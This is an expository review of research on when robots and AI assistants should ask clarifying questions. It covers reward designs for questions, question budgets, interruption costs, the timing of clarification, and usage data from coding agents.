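If a person wants one of two identical spoons on a table, asking about one of them halves the possibilities, since a "no" means the other spoon. Whitney, Rosen and colleagues tested questions like this in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, using a Baxter robot and a table with two bowls, two markers and two spoons. People asked for an item by speaking and pointing. According to Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017), when the robot is unsure, it hovers its gripper over its best guess and asks, "this one?"

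The robot scores its options in points. Picking the right item earns 10 points, picking the wrong one loses 12.5, asking a question loses 6, and waiting a moment loses 1. With two spoons left and a reliable answer, asking first is worth about 4 points. Picking up a spoon immediately is worth 22.5p − 12.5, where p is the probability that it is the right one. If the robot can't wait, it should therefore ask when it is less than about 73 percent sure. Whitney and colleagues adjusted these numbers until the robot was fast and accurate, so they don't measure how much people mind being questioned.

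Sixteen people made 54 requests each. In a third of the trials the robot never asked a question. In another third it asked at least once and kept asking until it was 95 percent sure. In the rest it asked only when it calculated that asking was better than not asking. Half the people stood close to items spread 45 centimetres apart. The others stood more than three metres away from items 15 centimetres apart, where the robot had trouble telling which one they were pointing at.

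In the crowded layout, asking when unsure improved accuracy by 11.1 percent over never asking. It took about 0.6 seconds longer than never asking, though that difference could be due to chance, and about a second less than always asking. In the spread-out layout, the robot was right more than 97 percent of the time under every rule, so always asking mainly added 3.3 seconds to each request.

In the crowded layout, always asking was slightly less accurate than asking when unsure, though Whitney and colleagues had expected it to be the most accurate rule. The difference was small enough to be chance, but the speech software also kept hearing "yes" as "hand", and every extra question risked the same error. When the robot never asked, it sometimes waited for more information while the person, unaware that it needed any, waited for the robot.

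Six of the 16 people wrongly thought afterward that the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of". Many had used such phrases, and the robot had then asked a question that settled which item they meant. A well-placed confirmation can make up for poor language understanding, but it can also keep the user from noticing the problem.

### Asking about what the person just did

A question can also be about the person's last action. *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (Idrees, Yun and colleagues, 2023) presents D4GR (Dialogue for Goal Recognition), which is meant for people who lose track of everyday tasks, for example because of dementia. Its sensors are unreliable, so an odd observation may reflect either a sensor error or a mistake by the person.

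In one example, a person who is making coffee goes to wash their hands, turns on the tap and turns it off again without using soap. This doesn't fit any task the robot knows, so it asks about the action it thinks most likely, always in the same form: "I believe that you just did [action], is this correct?" If the person says no, the robot suggests the next step, which here is using soap. The question thus also works as a reminder. Idrees and colleagues gave the robot 5 points for asking when the person had made a mistake, and took away 5 for asking when the person was doing the right thing or for naming the wrong action.

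In 880 simulated trials, people washed their hands, made hot drinks or stacked lettered blocks, sometimes switching between tasks or making mistakes. D4GR asked 68 percent fewer questions than a version that asked at every step. With the least reliable sensors, it identified the goal 1 percent more accurately than the same kind of system without questions, and the person's next step 4 percent more accurately in the kitchen and 2 percent in the block task. Asking at every step improved accuracy by another 3 percent for goals and 7 percent for next steps.

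Those are small gains for that many questions. The version that always asks also looks better here than it did with the Baxter robot, probably because it always asked the right question and the simulated people gave helpful answers. When people switched between tasks and the sensors were poor, D4GR was slightly less accurate than the system that never asked, because D4GR tended to ask about irrelevant actions.

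Idrees and colleagues also demonstrated D4GR on a small household robot called Kuri, but hadn't yet tested it with its intended users. Such a test matters a good deal for this kind of question, because D4GR assumes that a "yes" or "no" is right 99 percent of the time, and someone with dementia may not remember whether they used the soap.

### Rewarding the conversation that follows

The robots choose from a few fixed sentences, while a language model can ask anything. Developers have usually trained language models to give the reply that people rate highest when judging it by itself. A question looks poor by that standard because it hasn't helped yet. Two earlier projects changed the training to reward questions based on what they led to.

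*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to ask questions, with the help of two other models. One played a person with a detailed background, such as the owner of a small bistro who likes art and music. The other was given that background and wrote an ideal answer to the person's request. The model in training was given only the request. It held ten short conversations with the simulated person for each request, and the researchers selected the one that made the ideal answer most probable. They then trained the model on the selected conversations and repeated the process.

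After two rounds, the trained model's answers beat the original model's on 72 percent of tasks. A model trained only to ask questions may lose the ability to answer and just keep asking, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on its own final answers. When they used the ideal answers instead, the model began to make things up, probably because those answers contained facts about the person that no question had brought out.

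Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation:

reward of a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

The length penalty covers everything the user has to read and write, and a language model rates engagement. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. A model that answers immediately guesses that the user also wants to remove punctuation and common words. This reply scores higher on immediate helpfulness than a question about what the user needs. But after two or three simulated turns, the question scores much higher because it leads to a program that works.

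Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent. The instructed model worked less well than the trained one. It was slower, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether the trained model would have let people finish in fewer.

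Training also made the model ask more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent, and on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent.

### Learning to ask when answers are limited

People eventually stop answering questions, so an assistant should ask for the most useful information early. Which information is most useful depends on the user's purpose. Pranav and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The food may matter most in general, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the assistant should ask about the table.

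A small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained to ask about details missing from a request. Detailed descriptions of photographs were split into separate details, up to 15 of which were hidden, and the rest were rewritten as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the model asked. The model then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in it, which directly measures how much the questions achieved.

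When allowed one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2 percent of the details and the untrained model recovered 27.7 percent. Both recovered about 14 percent when they couldn't ask questions, so the training had improved the model's questions, not its guesses. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it usually stopped too early and recovered fewer details. Training it with users who might quit at any moment didn't help it deal with impatient users.

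A study with 76 people tested whether this also held for real users. In each of 456 rounds, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered questions for as long as they liked.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
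| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.016 |

Both gains are small on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, but the trained model's gain was nearly twice as large as the other. The model asked fewer and longer questions, and fewer of them were yes-or-no questions. Participants wrote longer answers, so the drop in the number of questions overstates how much effort they saved, though they did finish sooner.

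The participants also had the photograph in front of them the whole time, so they could look up any answer. Someone who is designing a poster from scratch may have no answer to a long, precise question about the background. The study compared the trained model's questions with those of the same small model before training, so it doesn't show how they compare with a much stronger model's questions.

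**Information gain as a reward.** *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains an even smaller model to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles customer requests. After each of the agent's tool calls, such as a search for an order, the small model decides whether to ask the user something. Its reward is

R = [log P(G | x, q, y) − log P(G | x)] / L

G is the text of the user's true goal, x is everything that has happened so far, q is the question, y is the answer, and L is the length of G. The reward is positive if the answer makes the true goal more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. Asking nothing earns zero, so the model has a reason not to ask when it has no useful question. In training, the simulated user had to avoid revealing the goal in reply to vague questions, because otherwise the model would learn to ask them.

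Before training, the small model asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly reduced the success rate of an agent built on Qwen3-8B. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task and raised the agent's success rate from 15.4 percent without questions to 17.8 percent. Training with a judge that rated how good each question looked gave a success rate of only 13.2 percent, so a question can look good to a judge without helping the agent. Allowing more questions raised the agent's success rate up to a point, after which it levelled off or fell.

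Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with 0.3 extra steps per task. Most of the gain came from 50 airline tasks, where it amounted to fewer than three tasks per agent. The Qwen3-8B agent succeeded on only 18 percent of tasks even when it had the user's full goal from the start, so most of its failures had little to do with missing information and asking questions could not have fixed them.

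### A budget for questions

Counting questions treats "Which size would you like?" the same as "Can you confirm your order number?" when the user has only one order and the agent can look it up. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, published in October 2026, propose a cost that tells them apart:

cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

Each question in a conversation adds 1 to the sum, plus up to 1 for reading effort and up to 1 for being avoidable. A language model rates how easy the question is to read, r, from 0 to 20, and how valuable it is, v, from 0 to 10. A question is valuable if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. A clear, necessary question with r = 18 and v = 9 adds 1.2. A muddled and mostly unnecessary one with r = 10 and v = 2 adds 2.3.

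To check the formula, two people read 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they agreed with the formula about which conversation was more tiring 75 percent of the time. The value rating alone did almost as well, at 73.6 percent, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance. Pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones, which fits the quicker rounds with Pranav and colleagues' wordier model. But the two readers were judging other people's conversations, and answering the questions yourself may feel different.

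Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions agents could ask. They tested eight models in four kinds of customer service, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Steps that company rules require, such as checking someone's identity, didn't count towards the limit. Without a limit, agents averaged 2.84 questions per conversation and 49.4 points out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
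|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their total score, but that includes roughly 35 points they would have earned without asking anything. A limit of one question lost half of the points that asking added. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the user. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a limit of three questions suits people who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of burden from questions. Just telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced that burden by only 16 percent.

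The right limit on questions also depends on the model. In telecom support, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per conversation and gained 31.9 points from them, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5 points. A strict limit makes sense for a model like GPT-4.1, but it would keep GPT-6 Astra from asking useful questions.

**Checking a question before asking it.** An agent limited to one question can still ask a poor one. Zhang and colleagues added a review step, in which the model compares each planned question with a record of the user's exact words and the facts it has already looked up, then approves, replaces or drops the question. Under the same limits, the review cut the cost by a further 13 percent and lowered the average score by less than a point. It dropped 20 percent of the low-value questions but only 5 percent of the high-value ones. Without the record, the review was no better at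 telling them apart, and the agents did slightly worse than with no review.

In the shopping tasks, the review sometimes wrongly dropped a question about the user's preference because the product page already listed the options. A page that offers a shirt in three sizes doesn't show which size the shopper wears. When the researchers required a proper reason for dropping each question, three of the models gained 5.2 points on these tasks.

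### Missing the important question

Rating the questions an agent asks doesn't show which others it should have asked. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, the user had about seven unstated requirements on average, and even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31 percent of them. Asking fewer questions would save these users some effort, but many would still get the wrong product.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models ask for the fact that matters most. A language model wrote 500 requests that each lacked something crucial. In one, a traveller with a downtown hotel and a budget of $100 a day asks where to find authentic local food but doesn't name the city. Another model marked each reply out of 10 and took off 4 points if the questions missed the most critical gap, for example by asking whether the traveller likes spicy food but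 not which city the hotel is in.

The average score across 25 models was 24.2 percent, and 12 of the older models scored below 10 percent because they almost never asked anything. Four of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62 and 81 percent. A reply that asks about the wrong thing can earn at most 6 points, so the highest-scoring model must have asked about the critical gap in more than half of the tests. Today's models may score higher.

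A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 scored 67 percent on asking clarifying questions, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit. Sturgeon and colleagues also point out that some experienced users know their request is vague and would rather get a useful answer immediately than be asked a question. That is reasonable when the assistant can make a sensible assumption, but sometimes it needs the missing detail, such as the city when a user wants a restaurant recommendation.

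## Asking without interrupting

A cook who is counting scoops of oats may lose count when the helper asks about nuts, even if the question is well worded. The calculations so far have used an invented number, such as 0.1, for the harm an interruption does. Researchers have measured this harm in experiments and found that it was mostly stress and annoyance, with hardly any lost time.

### What interruptions do to people

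In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tested whether it matters when people are interrupted. They had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and divide the tasks into steps. The researchers predicted that the best time to interrupt someone would be between two steps that most viewers recognised, and the worst would be in the middle of a step.

Sixteen people then corrected documents, summarised film clips and looked up academic papers, four times each. One time in four, nothing interrupted them. The other times, a news item filled the screen, and they had to choose a headline for it before continuing. It appeared at a predicted good moment, a predicted bad moment or a random one. In the editing task, a good moment was just after someone fixed a mistake, and a bad one was while they were still typing the correction.

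Annoyance was 56 percent higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, frustration 49 percent higher and time pressure 55 percent higher. People also rated the program as more respectful of their work when it chose the good moments. The timing had no measurable effect on how long they took.

Interrupting at good moments was reliably better than at random ones only for time pressure, so an assistant may gain more from avoiding the worst moments than from finding the best. But the experiment had only 16 people and could easily have missed a modest difference. One of the bad moments was also unusually bad, because the window covered a film clip that kept playing.

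Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) studied repeated questions in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*. They had 48 people, mostly German students, play a personnel manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of 12 emails. During two of them, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged every two minutes, and the person had to respond immediately. In one batch, the supervisor asked about personnel matters, such as how many employees were in that day. In the other, the supervisor asked about things unrelated to the emails, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

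| Average | No questions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, from 1 to 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The minutes exclude the time people spent on the supervisor's questions. People who kept getting questions finished their emails sooner, with no more errors and no less politeness. They wrote slightly shorter emails, and Mark and colleagues suggest that they sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. They also felt more stressed and frustrated after only about 20 minutes. A developer who tested an assistant by measuring only speed and errors might conclude that its questions do no harm. (People often repeat that it takes 23 minutes to recover from an interruption.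 This experiment contains no such result.)

Questions on the same topic as the emails were as stressful as unrelated questions about hot dogs, so an assistant can't assume that a question will be less disruptive just because it concerns the task. But none of the supervisor's questions helped anyone answer an email. People may mind a question less if it prevents a mistake, such as the assistant making them the wrong breakfast.

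### Less disruptive ways to ask

A question interrupts very little if the assistant asks it before starting work, because the person has just made the request and is already paying attention. If the person doesn't answer, the assistant has to either wait or start on a guess.

Asking early fails when nobody knows yet what to ask. The helper can ask about nuts before breakfast, but it won't discover the two open tubs of yogurt until it looks in the fridge. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between clients and freelance programmers on the job site Upwork. Of the requirements that clients left out of their first request and disclosed later, an average of 69 percent came up in the first quarter of the conversation. This supports asking early, but almost a third came up after that.

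The helper can also hold its question until a natural break, such as when the cook puts down the knife. People have more attention to spare between tasks, and Bailey and Konstan (2006) found that delaying a message by a few seconds to reach such a break makes it much less disruptive. Until it asks, the helper can't take the cook's silence as an answer, because the cook doesn't know there is a question.

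Finding the breaks is difficult. In Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment, a person in the background watched each participant's screen and triggered the window by hand. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, noted that existing systems for timing interruptions had no access to information about the user's task. BALI's interruption cost spaces out its questions but does not depend on what the cook is doing. A natural break may also come too late, for example when the hot milk is already on the oats.

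A third possibility is to leave the question where the person will see it and meanwhile do work that can be undone. The helper might write "Nuts?" on a notepad and wash the fruit. The question stays open until the person answers, and the helper shouldn't treat an hour of silence as a yes.

This suits much of what AI agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But undoing work still takes effort, and an agent that builds thirty steps on a wrong guess may have to redo most of them. It may also run out of safe work before the person looks at the notepad.

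With implicit confirmation, the helper announces "I'll start the parfait" and carries on unless the cook objects. Here silence counts as a yes, so its value depends on whether the cook heard. Suppose the helper gives the parfait a probability p, the cook hears the announcement with probability h, and a cook who hears a wrong plan always objects. After silence, the probability of a parfait is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − h))

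For a helper that starts out 70 percent sure, this gives:

| Chance that the cook hears | Probability of a parfait after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 65% | 87% |
| 90% | 96% |

In the earlier example where a wrong start ruined the ingredients, the helper needed to be more than 90 percent sure before it acted. Silence after an announcement would make it sure enough in a quiet kitchen, but not with the extractor fan on. People also don't object to some plans they did hear, because they are being polite or haven't realised what the plan involves, so the figures in the table are optimistic. The helper also has to leave time for an objection, because an announcement made while the milk is already pouring comes too late to help.

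Finally, the assistant can show a suggestion that disappears if the person ignores it, like the window in the Lumière prototype. The assistant acts only if the person accepts, so silence can't cause a wrong action. But silence leaves the assistant without any answer it needed, and it can't tell whether the person rejected the suggestion, meant to come back to it, or never saw it.

Even messages people can ignore take some attention. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked people to turn off their email notifications. Some then checked their email less often, but others checked it more. Participants knew that notifications distracted them, but they valued knowing what had arrived. Similarly, an assistant that hides its questions could lead a user to keep checking whether it is stuck.

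### Programming assistants that offer help unasked

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 people program with three versions of an assistant called Codellaborator. The plainest version responded only to requests and comments in the code. Another also started conversations and edited code on its own, based on what the programmer was doing. The full version added a visible cursor that showed where the assistant was working, and conversations that could be attached to particular lines.

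People understood the assistant's responses faster when it offered help unasked than when they had to request it. But without the cursor, its offers disrupted their work, and they often didn't know what it was doing. The full version reduced both problems. Some participants still felt they understood their own code less well and worried about maintaining it.

People took up 53 percent of the assistant's 398 unprompted offers. Another 12 percent disrupted their work, and they ignored or didn't notice the remaining 35 percent. If they missed all of that 35 percent, they noticed 65 percent of the offers. At that rate, a person's silence would raise the helper's confidence in a parfait from 70 percent to only 87 percent, which is not enough to risk ruining the ingredients.

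In a more recent study, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added an assistant called ProAIDE to a commercial code editor, and 15 professional developers used it in their ordinary work for five days. ProAIDE offered suggestions for improving code when a developer gave the editor's AI an ambiguous instruction, declined an edit the AI had proposed, or *committed* their work (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history). It made 229 offers, about three per developer per day.

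The developers engaged with 52 percent of the offers that followed a commit, and dismissed 62 percent of those that followed a declined edit. This fits the advice to wait for a natural break. Developers who tried an early version had given Kuo and colleagues the same advice, and one of them preferred to finish writing code before thinking about how to improve it.

The offers differed in more than timing, however, because the assistant offered to review finished work after a commit, but after a declined edit it offered more help to someone who had just turned its help down. Developers also took an average of 45 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions they hadn't asked for, compared with 101 seconds for responses they had requested, which may be partly because people request help with harder problems.

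In both studies, the assistants mostly offered help rather than asking what the person wanted. A developer loses little by ignoring a tip about tidier code, but if they ignore a question about what the program should do, the assistant still has to guess.

### When the answer comes too late

Several of these methods work by delaying the question or the answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, published in May 2026, measures how fast an answer loses its value. In 84 tasks with incomplete instructions, the researchers supplied the missing information partway through, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the information themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether they know when to ask.

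The missing piece could be the goal (what to produce), an input (such as where to find the data), or a constraint (such as which dates to include). Some tasks lacked background knowledge instead, but there were too few of them to show a pattern. The tasks were short jobs with software tools, office work in a simulated company, and repairs to real software. Four models attempted the tool tasks and three of them attempted the rest, for more than 6,000 runs in total. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

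| Tasks and missing information | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Tools, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Office, goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
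| Office, input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Repairs, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Repairs, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Repairs, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool tasks, supplying a missing goal at 10 percent raised success from 0.40 to 0.78, nearly as high as if the agent had known it from the start. At 30 percent the benefit was much smaller, and by 70 percent it was gone. One task was to export data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, but without further information the models produced JSON, which is meant mainly for programs. A message at 10 percent prevented the mistake. When it came at 50 percent, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90 percent all three had already finished in the wrong format.

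These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10 percent" means the first or second action. In other words, the agent needed to know the goal almost immediately. The success rates come from only 18 combinations of task and model, so 0.78 means 14 successes and 0.39 means 7.

The table gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that supplying a missing input stays useful for longer than supplying a missing goal, until about halfway. Their explanation sounds plausible: an agent can often find the right data by looking around. But in the tool tasks at 50 percent, supplying an input added 0.03 to the success rate and supplying a goal added 0.04. Most of the benefit had gone by 30 percent in both cases.

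The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the kind of information. In the repairs, supplying the goal 90 percent of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. But some repairs took only one action, so the late message arrived at the same point as the early one, which makes late answers look better than they were. In the office tasks, agents usually failed even with complete instructions, and timing made little difference.

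The abstract also contains the stronger claim that any kind of clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. The table contradicts this. In the repairs, late information of all three kinds was better than none, and constraints supplied at 90 percent raised success from 0.56 to 0.68. According to the main text, too, late constraints still helped. The clearest support for the claim comes from the tool tasks, where success was 0.25 with an input supplied at 90 percent and 0.33 with none, a difference of roughly two cases in 28.

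The claim that late information does harm is wrong as a general rule, and an agent that followed it would keep quiet when a late question could still help. Late information can do harm in particular cases, though. For example, the instructions for one office task didn't say that all figures should be in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to convert the figures they had already written, and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

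Late answers also waste work. In the office tasks, a fully informed agent would have skipped none of the actions taken before a message at 10 percent, but 22 percent of those taken before a message at 90 percent. In the repairs, the number of actions it would have skipped rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Some of these actions may have been useful exploration, so the figures probably overstate the waste.

An assistant that waits for a convenient moment may therefore ask when the answer is no longer much use. The developers Kuo and colleagues studied were most receptive just after a commit, when an assistant could usefully suggest a tidier function but it would be late to ask what the program was for. In the tool tasks, providing the goal after 30 percent of the work instead of 10 percent lowered the success rate by 0.28. Few people would accept that loss to avoid a moment's annoyance, but they might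 well accept the 0.10 drop when an input was delayed by a similar amount.

The conflict is less severe than it looks, because the timing study measures lateness in actions, not minutes. An agent that waits an hour for an answer goes no further down a wrong path. It loses an hour, which may not matter if the person is in a meeting but matters a lot if they are waiting for the result. So an agent can often ask about the goal, let the person answer when it suits them, and meanwhile do only work that doesn't depend on the answer. If there is no such work and the result is urgent, it has to interrupt or guess.

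### Asking first or asking throughout

In principle, an agent that can ask questions at any time can do everything an agent limited to asking at the start can, and more. Li and colleagues tested whether this freedom helps. They built 100 programming tasks from real Upwork jobs, each paying at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client who knew all the requirements. A second model checked the client's replies before the agent saw them. The agent succeeded at a task only if the finished software passed every test.

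Two models did all the tasks in two ways. In one version, the agent could ask any number of questions and then wrote the software without further contact. In the other, it could switch between asking and programming. The table also includes agents that never asked questions and agents that had the complete requirements from the start.

| Tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
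| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions throughout | 26% | 13% |
| Questions first, then programming | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements given | 75% | 71% |

Agents did much better when they asked first than when they could ask throughout. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent asked first, and 7 only when it could ask throughout. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the numbers were 29 and 3. Agents that asked first also did better when the researchers questioned them about the requirements, by 13 points for Luna and 22 for Flash.

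Li and colleagues suggest that agents that learn requirements while programming mix up their old assumptions with the new information. That would fit the rounding errors in the timing study. Agents that could ask later may instead have started programming too soon. The two models were the cheapest of the nine in the study, and a stronger model might handle questions during programming better. Asking throughout was still clearly better than never asking, which is further evidence against the claim that late clarification is worse than none.

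When agents ask first, they stop asking too early. There was no limit on questions, and the simulated client never got tired of them, but across the nine models, agents had obtained full details of only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements, on average, when they started programming. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 percent of the tasks. An agent that can't ask again later needs to be more thorough at the start, but a real client might not put up with the extra questions.

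### How often agents ask and people step in

The timing study also let agents ask questions and looked at when they did. Three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first one came on average 43 percent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

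The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems unfair because every task lacked information, and the prompt warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Under those conditions, 52 percent looks low and zero is remarkable.

The lateness of the questions is harder to judge, because supplying the goal didn't improve success in the office tasks at any point. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3 percent of sessions, compared with 11 percent. The researchers suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than the number, but they also describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific. The gap could easily come from other differences in the two models' abilities. All of these models are now old.

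Records of real use show how often people step in themselves. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. Anthropic analysed about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code.

| Source | How often the agent asks | How often people step in |
|---|---|---|
| *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, three models | 52%, 23% and 0% of sessions | not possible |
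| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code | about 3% of turns | interrupt in 4.5% of turns, push back after about 46% |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | more often than people interrupt | interrupt in 5 to 9% of turns |

A turn is one request and everything the agent does in response, and a session can contain many turns, so the rates per turn and per session aren't directly comparable. Sessions in *SWE-chat* average about 13 turns. If an agent asked at random in 3 percent of turns, about a third of 13-turn sessions would include a question. Some real requests have nothing missing, so a low rate isn't necessarily a fault.

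The 46 percent figure includes every time a language model judged that a user had corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Something often seems to go wrong, then, but not always because the agent misread the goal. Some cases are clearly misunderstandings. One user asked for a change to a README file, the page that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

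Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupt Claude Code more often than it asks them questions, and Anthropic found the opposite. Both analysed the same product, so the difference probably comes from who was using it and what counted as a question. The programmers Baumann and colleagues studied were early users of a logging tool, and the data may leave out sessions whose results the user abandoned. Their example of an agent's question comes from a special tool for asking, so they may not have counted questions at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic had a much larger sample, but it was assessing its own product and used Claude to classify the sessions.

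According to Anthropic, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of its stops had little to do with an unclear goal. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of them and clarified a vague or incomplete request in only 13 percent. When people interrupted it, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). The agent might have prevented some of those interruptions by asking, if it had known that it was missing something.

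People change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to prefer watching and stepping in when they object, rather than approving every step. In effect, they are using implicit confirmation, which works as long as they are watching.

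People are especially likely to object when Claude Code finishes a plan, which it can write before changing anything. The step that ends planning makes up only 0.1 percent of all the actions in *SWE-chat*, but it was the last action before 14.7 percent of interruptions. At that point the user can see what the agent has understood, and there is no code to undo if the agent has misunderstood.

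## Whether answers remove misunderstandings

Suppose the cook wants a parfait with plain yogurt, and the fridge holds two open tubs, one plain and one vanilla. For a question to help, the helper has to notice that it doesn't know which tub to use, and ask about the yogurt rather than the glass. The cook has to know the answer and say it in a way the helper understands, and the helper has to take the right tub. The cook also has to keep wanting plain yogurt until the parfait is ready.

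If each of these five steps goes right nine times in ten, all five go right only 59 percent of the time. The other 41 percent of parfaits can still be right, because a helper that simply picks a tub is right half the time. Counting only correct parfaits therefore can't distinguish a helper that asks well from one that guesses well.

The cook can still catch a mistake by looking at the parfait before eating it, but people seem to look less closely after answering questions.

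### Vague requests in real conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude on its website over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, a language model labelled the conversations, and the researchers saw only statistics for groups of similar ones. Friction, which they define as anything that slows or blocks the user's progress, occurred in 49.7 percent of the conversations.

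| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| Vague request that the model also misread | 42.0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 28.5% |
| Vague request alone | 18.8% |
| Model made something up | 8.3% |
| User with hostile intent | 0.6% |

Vague requests played a part in about 61 percent of the conversations with friction, or 30 percent of all conversations. In most of those cases, the model also settled on a wrong reading when it could have asked what the user meant. The labels don't show whether the model noticed that other readings were possible. They also count rounds of clarifying questions as friction, so some of these conversations may have gone as well as they could have.

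By the study's rating, people's requests were only 21 percent more specific for high-stakes tasks than for throwaway ones, but their conversations were nearly twice as long, at 12.4 turns compared with 6.5. People seem to sort out many of the details during the conversation.

When friction occurred, 79 percent of users actively tried to fix it. About half supplied missing information or corrected the model directly, and 22 percent reworded their request. Giving the model new information seems to work better than repeating the same request. Supplying information or correcting the model had a good outcome 62 percent of the time, asking it questions 67 percent, and challenging its reasoning 82 percent. Rewording was less reliable, ending badly in 20 percent of cases when the user changed only the language and in 40 percent when they removed an image and tried again.

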